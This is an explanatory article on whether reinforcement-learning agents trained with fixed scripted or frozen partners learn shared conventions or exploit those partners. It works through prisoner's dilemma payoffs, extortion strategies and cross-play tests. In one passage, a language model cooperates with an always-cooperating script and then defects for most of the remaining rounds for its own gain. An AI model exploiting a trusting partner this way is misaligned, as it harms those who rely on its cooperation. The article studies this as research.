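# Learning agents trained with fixed partners: do they adopt conventions or exploit?

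## What is a fixed partner, and what counts as a convention or as exploitation?

Researchers often train artificial agents to act alongside others by having one agent, the learner, play many games with a fixed partner, a co-player whose rule of behaviour stays the same throughout training. The partner may be a few lines of hand-written code, an already trained neural network, or a recording. The learner may adopt the partner's way of doing things, so that both do well, or it may find a way to profit from a partner that cannot change. Work on which of these happens, and when, draws on game theory, machine learning, evolutionary robotics and the philosophy of convention.

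Both conventions and exploitation can occur in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the ten-round version in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Against a script that always cooperates, a learner earns 30 points by always cooperating and 50 by always defecting, while the script's total falls from 30 to zero. Tit for tat is a script that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a learner that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, compared with 30 for always cooperating. A learner that knew which round was the last could still defect in that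 round alone and earn 32. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), when the game has no foreseeable end, a self-interested player's best strategy against tit for tat is to cooperate at every step.

In practice too, learning agents can either exploit a fixed partner or cooperate with it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, paired a selfish learner with partners whose policies never changed. The agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, and to cooperate with one that responded to defection by defecting for a while, much as tit for tat does.

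An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next, often as probabilities over the available actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a game, usually with later rewards counting for less. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable. Artificial evolution scores a population of policies, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Both procedures push the learner towards a best response, which is the policy that gets the highest return with its partner.

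### Partners that do not learn and partners that do not react

A scripted partner follows rules that a person wrote by hand, such as tit for tat. A frozen partner learned its policy earlier and no longer updates it. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), for example, one language model continues training while it plays Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, against a frozen language model. A playback partner is a recording of an agent's earlier behaviour.

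None of these partners learns, but some react to the other player's moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) uses five fixed opponents for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Three ignore what the other player does: one always cooperates, one always defects, and one chooses at random. The other two, tit for tat and grim, react. Grim cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for good, so a single move by the learner can change all of grim's later moves even though its rule stays the same.

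A frozen network with a memory can look even more like a learner, because it may adjust within a game as it observes more of its co-player, but it starts every game with the same rule. A recording is less responsive than even the simplest script. It repeats the same movements whatever the learner does and however the surroundings change, whereas a scripted robot can steer around an obstacle that someone has moved.

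The difference matters because a learner can influence a partner that reacts. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a cooperative cooking game with partners whose policies were fixed. They gave the learner an extra action that set which part of the work the partner did. Such a learner can gain by finding out what its partner is good at and assigning work to match. If the partner is a recording, the learner can only adapt to actions that will happen anyway.

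### What a convention is

Most philosophical discussion of convention starts from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 otherwise, so there are two equally good solutions.

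A convention, for Lewis, is a solution of this kind that keeps itself going. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
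4. Everyone wants general conformity, so long as all or all but one conform.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the actual one, for which the same preference would hold if people followed it.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked just as well. The second and fourth clauses explain why the convention lasts, since each driver keeps right because the others do.

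Machine-learning researchers need a version that they can check by running agents together. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, provide one for tasks in which both agents receive the same reward. Write J(π, π′) for the expected return when policies π and π′ play together, so that J(π, π) is what a policy earns with a copy of itself. A convention is then a set of policies, and two margins, ε and δ, mark its borders. For any two policies in the same convention,

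J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and for any two policies from different conventions,

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

where ε is small and δ is larger than ε. Suppose that every driving policy earns 10 with its own copy, that ε is 1 and that δ is 6. Two policies that keep right must then earn at least 9 together, and a policy that keeps right must earn at most 4 with one that keeps left. Both conventions may be worth exactly the same to those who follow them and still clash.

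Real sets of policies may not divide this neatly. Sriraman and colleagues point out that training from different random starting points can produce policies A, B and C where A works with B and B works with C, but A fails with C. They therefore test which of their policies are incompatible instead of assuming it.

An older definition comes from game theory. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game, where an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. The paper also gives an example in which one player's choice is fixed. Five agents each pick A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that made the same pick. If all are free to choose, all-A and all-B are both equilibria, and everyone earns 4. If one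 agent must pick A, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four pick B and earn 3 each, while the fixed agent earns nothing. With only two players, a learner whose partner is fixed on A can earn a point only by picking A too.

### Can a script share a convention?

On a strict reading of Lewis, a learner and a scripted partner cannot have a convention. A script has no expectations or preferences about what the learner does, so the second, third and fourth clauses of his definition fail, and so does the common knowledge requirement. The learner may not satisfy these conditions either, if it is a small network that has only become more likely to repeat rewarded actions.

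Several philosophers think that Lewis's definition requires too much. In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with similar effort, whether or not they know it. Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models to argue that conventions of meaning can arise without reasoning about what others will do, and that chance can decide which one takes hold. Ruth Millikan defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, and she doesn't think rationality is essential to sustaining it. On accounts like these, agents can follow a convention without having expectations about each other.

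*Convention for One* extends the idea to a single person. A woman who wakes at night tips over her medicine bottle to tell her later self that she has taken her pill. By the time the later self sees the bottle, the earlier self can no longer change, which makes her something like a fixed partner, though she chose the signal with her later self in mind.

Even the more permissive accounts of convention don't fully fit a learner with a fixed partner. In Skyrms's models, every party's behaviour responds to how well it does, but a fixed partner's behaviour does not. A script that keeps left will go on keeping left among drivers who keep right, even though it crashes each time. Only the learner's behaviour depends on the other party's. The learner can still adopt a convention from its partner, in the sense that several ways of coordinating would have worked, it settled on the partner's, and it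 would have settled on another had the partner followed that one. This behavioural sense is weaker than Lewis's, but researchers can establish it by experiment without deciding what a network expects.

A learner that cooperates with tit for tat has found a best response to a conditional cooperator, a player that cooperates as long as the other does. Whether the learner has also joined a convention depends on the definition. Robert Sugden counts such reciprocity as a convention, but Lewis's definition excludes it, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma is better off if the other cooperates, whatever the player itself does, and so has no wish for conformity as such.

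### Exploitation, and what replaces it when the reward is shared

In a social dilemma, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) define it, a player who commits to cooperating always gives the other player a way to earn more at the cooperator's expense. Exploitation likewise means that the learner raises its own return and leaves the partner worse off than it would be under the cooperation that the partner's policy makes possible.

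Whether a learner exploits its partner depends partly on what cooperation was available. A learner that defects against a script that always defects earns 1 point a round instead of 0 and cuts the script's earnings from 5 to 1, but this isn't exploitation because the script never offered cooperation. A partner that chooses by coin toss is harder to classify. Defecting raises the learner's average from 1.5 to 3 and lowers the partner's from 4 to 0.5, but the partner's cooperative moves were random, not a conditional offer.

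The same behaviour can be both exploitation and optimal play. Chaipat and colleagues show a full game in which a language model cooperated with the always-cooperating script for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The model's weights did not change during the game; it worked from a record of recent rounds. They score defection there as the best action, which is correct if one counts only the model's own points. The script does not mind losing points, so its losses matter to the extent that it stands in for someone who would.

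Exploitation in the strict sense is impossible in a common-payoff game, where every player gets the same reward. Let J(π, σ) be the return that both players receive when the learner uses policy π and the fixed partner uses policy σ. If the learner switches from π to π′, both players' returns change by J(π′, σ) − J(π, σ), so the learner can't gain at the partner's expense. Much of the research on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement, uses this setting or one close to it. Mon-Williams and colleagues note that teammates in that field may have slightly different goals, but never conflicting ones.

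A learner can overfit to its training partner, which means that its behaviour works with that partner but fails with others that should be compatible. The two margins of the *ConventionPlay* definition help to distinguish overfitting from a clash of conventions. Suppose a learner trains with a car that keeps right and always brakes two metres before a junction. If it later crashes into cars that keep left, it has met a different convention, and the definition predicts a large loss. If it crashes into cars that keep right but brake a little later, it has overfitted, because it learned its partner's habits along with the rule of the road.

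The remedies differ as well. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) say that training a best response to a mixture of policies makes an agent more robust, but leaves open which of several incompatible conventions it should follow in the group it will join. Their example is a self-driving car that learns in simulation never to hit its training partners, then drives on the wrong side of the road in the society it enters.

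In a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, exploitation and overfitting can both occur, even in the same learner.

### Signals

Some coordination requires one player to pass information to the other. In Lewis's example, a sexton watches the British troops and signals to Paul Revere by hanging no lantern in the belfry if they are staying put, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. A signal, in this sense, is an action by one agent that varies with a fact the other cannot observe, and that the other can use to choose its own action. Which signal goes with which fact is arbitrary as long as both sides use the same code, so signalling is itself a coordination problem.

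In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) follow the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and her colleagues in defining implicit communication as "conveying information that is inherent in behavior but which is not deliberately ...". Explicit communication is a deliberate exchange. This distinction depends on intent, so it is awkward to apply to artificial agents without ascribing mental states to them.

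Grupen and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit communication by what each agent can observe and do. Their agents chase a target, and each one observes its own position, its teammate's and the target's. Communication is explicit if an agent also sends messages that its teammate receives as an extra input. It is implicit if the only information comes from the teammate's position. By this definition, a fixed partner can signal without intending to, and a learner can come to read signals even from a recording. A recording cannot respond to the learner's signals, but a reactive script can if its rules take the relevant behaviour into account.

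### Why researchers hold the partner fixed

Researchers use fixed partners partly to save on training, since a script needs none and a frozen network needs no further training. Every learner also meets the same partner, so differences in the results come from the learners or from chance. Researchers can also set the partner's traits by hand. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied how many time steps their partners had to wait between actions on each of two kitchen tasks, so they knew exactly how skilled each partner was when they looked for traces of that skill in the learner's memory.

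Fixing the partner also makes training more stable. When several agents learn at once, each faces a problem that shifts as the others change. Grupen and colleagues list this among the reasons simple independent learning failed on their chasing task.

Lastly, the fixed partner may represent someone the learner will meet later. An agent that joins human traffic or an existing team will hardly change the group's established habits, so a partner that never changes is a fair model of such a group. It is a worse model of one person over many encounters. Unlike a script that always cooperates, people usually stop cooperating when they keep losing to a defector.

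## What should a learner do, in theory, against a partner that never changes?

To a learner, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment. The partner may react to what the learner does, but an unchanging rule determines how likely each reaction is. The learner can therefore ignore what its partner wants or expects and treat the game as a single-agent decision problem.

### Folding the partner into the environment

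The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and the action together determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that a fixed partner leaves the learner with a problem of this kind. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action a and the partner takes action b, and let R(s, a, b) be the learner's reward. If the partner takes action b in state s with probability σ(b | s), the learner faces these transition probabilities and rewards:

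T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) R(s, a, b)

The partner now appears only as weights in an average. For a script that plays the prisoner's dilemma by coin toss, the second formula gives ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5 for cooperating and ½·5 + ½·1 = 3 for defecting. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, and this policy is a best response to the partner.

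If the partner's moves depend on the last K rounds, the state must include those rounds, and Zhu and Lin show that the learner needs to remember no more than that. One round is enough for tit for tat. It is also enough for grim, because grim is already punishing if it defected in the last round.

Sometimes the partner's next move depends on something the learner cannot see, such as the internal memory of a frozen network. The problem is then partially observable, and the learner has to infer the hidden part from what has happened so far. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) treats the problem this way for partners that use any rule to choose actions from past observations, even a learning algorithm. The same difficulty arises when the partner follows a script drawn from a set and the learner does not know which one. According to *Sample-Efficient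 Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), a learner that remembers everything can overcome this difficulty by treating the whole history as the state.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen, but not when everyone is learning at once. Methods designed for a single agent keep their guarantees with a fixed partner. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the return from taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible afterwards. Littman and Stone (2001) note in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best response to a fixed opponent, provided that its states record enough of the past.

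### The prisoner's dilemma, script by script

Whether the best response is cooperative depends on the payoffs and the partner's script. Suppose the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, has no known last round. A point earned one round later is worth γ points now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of r in every round is then worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

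Against a script that always cooperates, defecting earns 5 a round and is the best choice at every discount factor, because the learner's actions don't affect the script's next move.

Tit for two tats is more forgiving than tit for tat because it defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. A learner can therefore defect every other round without being punished. It earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while the script averages 1.5, half of what it would earn from steady cooperation. Defecting twice and then cooperating once earns the learner 5, 5, 0, an average of only 10/3. If the learner maximizes its long-run payoff, alternating is its best response.

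Because tit for tat copies the learner's last move, the learner's problem has just two states: the script is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Some best response picks one definite action in each state. Play begins with the script about to cooperate. A learner that cooperates in this state will do so for ever. If it defects instead, it must then choose between defecting again, which it will repeat for ever, and cooperating, which brings it back to where it started. This leaves three courses of play to compare:

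- Constant cooperation earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ).
- Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²).

Cooperation is at least as good as constant defection if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. Cooperation is at least as good as alternation if

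3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5/(1 − γ²).

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), this simplifies to 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3. Alternation sets the stricter condition, so cooperation is a best response only when γ meets this threshold.

| Discount factor | Constant cooperation | Constant defection | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.32 |

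Below 2/3 the learner exploits tit for tat as well, since the script gets less from either kind of defection than from steady cooperation.

A learner that cooperates with tit for tat may not have become a conditional cooperator. In their work on social dilemmas, Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the best reply to a player committed to tit for tat is to always cooperate, rather than to play tit for tat. The two replies look identical as long as both sides cooperate, so training with this one partner gives the learner no reason to retaliate against defectors, and a partner that defects could then exploit it.

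### Probing an unknown partner

A learner that trains with one script over many games has time to find out how the script reacts. Suppose instead that it plays a single game of ten equally weighted rounds with a partner that either always cooperates or retaliates. Let q be the probability that the partner is the kind that retaliates. If the learner always cooperates, it earns 30 with either partner but never finds out which one it has.

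If the retaliator is tit for tat, the learner can defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. If the partner cooperates in round 2, the learner defects from round 3 on; if the partner defects, the learner keeps cooperating.

- With always-cooperate, the probe earns 5 + 3 + 8·5 = 48, a gain of 18 over constant cooperation.
- With tit for tat, it earns 5 + 0 + 8·3 = 29, a loss of 1.

Probing raises the learner's expected score if 18(1 − q) > q, where q is the probability that the partner retaliates. This holds when q is below 18/19, so the learner should probe even if it is 90% sure that its partner retaliates. The threshold is this high because a partner playing tit for tat forgives quickly.

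A grim retaliator defects in every round after its partner's first defection. A learner that defects against it in round 1 can't restore cooperation by cooperating in round 2, so the better plan is to defect from the start and keep defecting.

- With always-cooperate, this earns 10·5 = 50, a gain of 20.
- With grim, it earns 5 + 9·1 = 14, a loss of 16.

Now the learner gains on average only if 20(1 − q) > 16q, so q must be below 5/9. If the learner can instead defect just once, in a known last round, it earns 32 with any of these partners, and the limits fall to 16/17 for tit for tat and 1/2 for grim.

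*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes two kinds of grim partner. The hair-trigger version defects for good after one defection, and the two-strikes version does so after two. A learner could safely defect once against the two-strikes partner, but it cannot know beforehand which version it has met, and *Melting Pot 2.0* concludes that it does better to cooperate. The ten-round payoffs support this advice. One defection gains 2 points against the two-strikes partner. Against the hair-trigger partner, a learner that defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2 and defects from then on earns 5 + 0 + 8·1 = 13, a loss of 17 compared with cooperating throughout. Defecting once to test the partner is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 2 partners in 19 have a hair trigger.

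The learner also needs memory to act on what it finds from a probe. Against always-cooperate, both players cooperate in round 2, and the learner should then defect. Against tit for tat, both cooperate in round 3, and the learner should keep cooperating. If it remembered only the last round, it could not tell these situations apart. Zhu and Lin prove more generally that when the partner comes from a known mix of scripts, each with a short memory, the best response may need more memory than any fixed number of rounds, and it is hard to compute. Robert Axelrod worked on a problem of this kind when he used artificial evolution to breed strategies against a set of fixed scripts.

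### When the partner settles the convention

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose each gets 2 for attending their favourite concert together, 1 for attending the other one together and 0 for going alone. If the partner always goes to Bach, a learner that prefers Stravinsky gets 1 by going to Bach and 0 by going to Stravinsky. It therefore conforms to the convention it likes less, because the partner will never join it at Stravinsky.

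The learner conforms only if the partner chooses Bach often enough. If the partner goes to Bach with probability b, the learner's expected payoff is b from Bach and 2(1 − b) from Stravinsky, so Bach is the better choice only if b is above 2/3.

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first and leaves the other to respond. Littman and Stone wrote a script called Bully that plays this way. It works out how a self-interested follower would respond to each action if Bully repeated it for ever, then repeats the action that would earn Bully the most. They tested it in chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both get 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Bully never swerves, and it averaged about 3.37 against Q-learners, just short of the maximum because the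 learners made some random moves to explore. The learners mostly swerved and got about 1.5 a round, half of what they would have earned if both drivers had swerved. The game has two stable patterns, and the learners conformed to the one that favoured Bully.

When both players prefer the same convention, a committed partner can help the learner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study games with a risky option that pays well only if both players choose it. Each player gets a if both take the risk and d if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets c and the other gets b. Taking the risk is worthwhile if the partner does so with a probability of at least

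p* = (d − c)/(a + d − b − c).

In Littman and Stone's version, called assurance, a = 3, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1, so p* is 1/2. Two simple Q-learners playing each other sometimes settled on the good outcome and sometimes on the bad one, and averaged only 1.43. Bully, which takes the risky option in this game, averaged 2.85, and its partners earned slightly more. A script that always played safe would have led the learners to the worse convention just as reliably.

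Economists have a similar result for players with reputations. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) describes a long-lived player who keeps taking the Stackelberg action until the short-lived players it meets expect it and respond accordingly. A learner trained with a fixed partner learns the same expectation from its rewards. Whoever scripts the partner therefore chooses the convention, perhaps without meaning to.

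Signalling works the same way. Lewis's lantern example, with three reports and three signals, allows 3·2·1 = 6 equally good codes. Garrido-Merchán notes that when agents share a reward, each can know the value of the best joint plan without knowing which of several equally good plans to follow. Two agents that learn a code together have to solve this problem. If the sender's code is fixed, only one reading of the lanterns is always right, and the receiver can learn it one signal at a time from the responses that earn a reward. If the receiver is fixed, the sender can likewise learn which signal produces the right response to each fact.

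The fixed partner also limits how well the two can communicate. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, for both land and sea, the receiver's best option is to prepare for whichever is more likely. If the receiver is fixed and ignores the lanterns, the sender has no reason to prefer one signal over another.

### When the partner exploits the learner

Commitment can pay in the prisoner's dilemma too. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found fixed scripts that claim most of the gains from cooperation, yet leave the learner with no better reply than to cooperate. The scripts look back only one round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each thing that can have happened in that round:

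| Last round | Probability that the script now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the script cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These values are for an extortion factor of 3, meaning the script's average score exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the learner's does.

A short count shows why. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, in the order of the table. The script cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Since each of its moves depends on the round before, the same share must equal (11/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ + (7/26)v₃. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 26 gives

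−4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ = 0,

however the learner plays. Now write S for the script's average score and L for the learner's. From the payoffs,

S − 1 = 2v₁ − v₂ + 4v₃

L − 1 = 2v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃

and so (S − 1) − 3(L − 1) = −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃, which is zero. Therefore S − 1 = 3(L − 1). Press and Dyson reached this relation through a determinant that the script's probabilities force to zero, and so they called such scripts zero-determinant strategies.

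Every point that the learner adds to its own average now adds three to the script's. Suppose that the learner always cooperates, and let x be the share of rounds in which the script does so too. Then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11. The scores are

S = 3·(7/11) + 5·(4/11) = 41/11 ≈ 3.73

L = 3·(7/11) + 0·(4/11) = 21/11 ≈ 1.91

in agreement with Press and Dyson's figures. No cleverer policy could earn the learner more. In each of the four possible outcomes of a round, three times the script's payoff plus twice the learner's comes to at most 15, so 3S + 2L ≤ 15. Putting S = 3L − 2 into this gives 11L ≤ 21. If the learner defects throughout, it ends up with 1 a round.

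The learner is therefore better off cooperating, even though its partner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and it earns well below the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. By the definition of exploitation used for learners, the fixed partner is now exploiting the learner. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of scripts, with an extortion factor of 1. A researcher who recorded only how often the learner cooperates might not be able to tell which of the two scripts it had trained with.

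Some scripts in the family fix the learner's average reward no matter how it plays. A script's author can set that average anywhere between 1 and 3. For example, a script that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, gives the learner an average of 2 whether it always cooperates or always defects. Every policy is a best response to such a script, so neither cooperation nor exploitation earns more in the long run.

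Press and Dyson also simulated a learner that improved its policy in small steps against a script with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs, the script ended up with its maximum score, about 3.94, and the learner with about 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. They also note that refusing to cooperate in the hope of better terms is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy.

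People also give in to such scripts under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which people played against computer players that used either extortionate or more generous scripts. The extortionate players earned more than the generous ones when the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

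In the discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that extortion defeats itself in an evolving population, because successful extortioners multiply until they mostly meet each other and then get nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that extortion would spread in nature, but it does not protect a learner whose only partner is a fixed extortioner. Press and Dyson's result also concerns long-run averages in a game without discounting. According to Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, researchers still don't fully understand this kind of control over payoffs in discounted games and for players with long memories.

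### Why real learners miss the best response

Q-learning's guarantee assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. In practice, it may rarely try the sequence of moves that matters. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes a planning agent that learned to cooperate with tit for tat and with a stricter version called two-tit-for-tat, but not with three-tit-for-tat. If a script returns to cooperation only after three cooperative moves in a row, a learner that has settled on defection and cooperates in 5% of rounds to explore will make those three moves about once in 8,000 attempts. Each cooperative move also lowers its score by a point before any benefit appears.

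Random exploration ends cooperation with grim, which defects forever after its partner defects once. A learner that defects at random in 5% of rounds gets through 50 rounds without a defection only about 8% of the time, so it seldom finds out what lasting cooperation is worth. A highly skilled partner can also slow learning. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's coin-collecting game, an untrained learner paired with a fully trained selfish player learned slowly because its partner took the coins so quickly.

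Learners that improve in small steps can also get stuck. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) derives how a policy's average payoff against a fixed opponent depends on its four probabilities of cooperating. The payoff can have several local peaks, so a learner may reach a policy that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. Press and Dyson's ten simulated learners did not get stuck this way, so the risk depends on the partner's strategy.

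Even a learner that finds a best response may have found only one of several. Glynatsi and Knight point out that against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection ties with a policy that would cooperate half the time after mutual defection. Mutual defection never occurs with this partner, so the learner can't discover how the two policies differ, though the difference would matter against a partner that defects.

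To cooperate with a conditional cooperator, the learner must also give enough weight to future rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to train a learner with their own version of tit for tat as its partner in a modified game of Pong. The threat of punishment would work there only if the learner hardly discounted later rewards, but their training method became unstable when discounting was that low.

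Short memory also causes a less obvious problem. Littman and Stone trained two Q-learners, each against tit for tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold of 2/3. Tit for tat averaged 2.947 points a round, close to full cooperation, with the learner that remembered its own last move, but only 1.383 with the learner that remembered nothing. Tit for tat's total never differs from its opponent's by more than 5 points, so each learner's average was practically the same as tit for tat's.

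The forgetful learner could have played the best response, since cooperating in every round requires no memory, but it had trouble learning that cooperation was better in the long run. With only one state, it estimated the same future reward for both actions, and defection always brought more in the current round. The punishment for defecting came one round later, when the learner had no record of its previous action.

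Zhu and Lin, like Press and Dyson, show that a learner gains nothing by remembering more than one round against a single script that looks back one round. A longer memory can help against several opponents. Glynatsi and Knight compared the best policies they could find for a player that remembers one round and for a player that also takes account of its opponent's first two moves. Over 152 randomly chosen pairs of opponents, the player with the longer memory never did worse and often did better, presumably because the opening moves helped it tell its two opponents apart.

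## How can an experiment tell a shared convention from exploitation?

A learner's training score is the return it earns with its training partner, and very different policies can earn the same return with that partner. In an invented example, two delivery robots share a corridor with a narrow doorway halfway along, and each robot's return is the number of parcels it delivers in a shift. The fixed partner is a frozen network that keeps right and brakes when another robot is in its way. Two copies of it deliver 10 parcels each. Three learners train with this partner, and each ends up delivering 10 parcels too.

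- Learner A keeps right and takes turns at the doorway.
- Learner B does the same, but it won't enter the doorway until the other robot has stopped on a certain floor tile. The training partner always stops there, and B has picked up the habit too.
- Learner C drives down the middle and relies on the other robot to brake. It corners badly and would deliver only 7 parcels if it kept right and waited its turn.

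A has learned the convention, B has overfitted and C exploits its partner. The training score is the same for all three, but other pairings (also invented) bring out the differences:

| Pairing | Whose return | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Learner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training partner | Partner | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Unseen robots that keep right | Learner | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Unseen robots that keep right | Partner | 9 | 3 | 4 |
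| Own copy | Each robot | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Robots that keep left | Learner | 2 | 2 | 9 |

### Cross-play with unseen partners

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. If those partners follow the same convention as the training partner, a good result rules out overfitting. B fails because it blocks the doorway while waiting for a stop that never happens, whereas A loses only one parcel. But C does as well as A, since its strategy works with any robot that brakes for obstacles. An agent that passes this test has therefore learned something that works with the whole group, which could be the group's convention or a weakness its members share.

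Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how much agents lose in cross-play, called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixed agents from different runs. Let D̄ be the average return of pairs that trained together and Ō the average return of mixed pairs. The proportional loss is

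R₋ = (D̄ − Ō)/D̄.

In a game of laser tag on a small map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 and mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest of three maps, the score fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-gathering game and 2.2% in a pathfinding game. Lanctot and colleagues say this is presumably because those games don't require coordination. Both agents were learning in these experiments, but the formula for the loss works equally well for a learner and a frozen partner.

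This measure cannot detect exploitation, though, because its returns are sums over both players, and a point that moves from one player to the other leaves the sum unchanged. For the robots, the training pair's return replaces D̄ and the return with unseen right-keepers replaces Ō. The loss is then (20 − 18)/20 = 10% for A, (20 − 6)/20 = 70% for B, and (14 − 13)/14, or about 7%, for C. The exploiter, C, therefore has the best result.

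A large loss is also ambiguous if nobody has checked which conventions the partners follow. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports that training agents together often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among those agents. Two runs may therefore settle on different conventions, and their agents will coordinate poorly with each other even if neither has odd habits.

A small loss may only mean that the agents are too alike, because agents from different seeds still share their code and training method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore also mixes agents from separate implementations, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds partners trained by other methods.

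### Copies and partners with another convention

Pairing a learner with a copy of itself shows what happens when both sides follow the same policy. A policy that succeeds only because the other side gives way will do badly. Two copies of C meet in the middle of the corridor and neither brakes. A learner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma also does badly, because its copy defects too.

B passes this test, however, because both copies stop on the tile. An agent can also do well with copies of itself but badly with other partners. Sriraman and colleagues compared four training methods in a matching game whose conventions had unequal payoffs. The method whose agents did best with their own copies did worst with scripted partners that each stuck to one convention. The reverse was true of another method.

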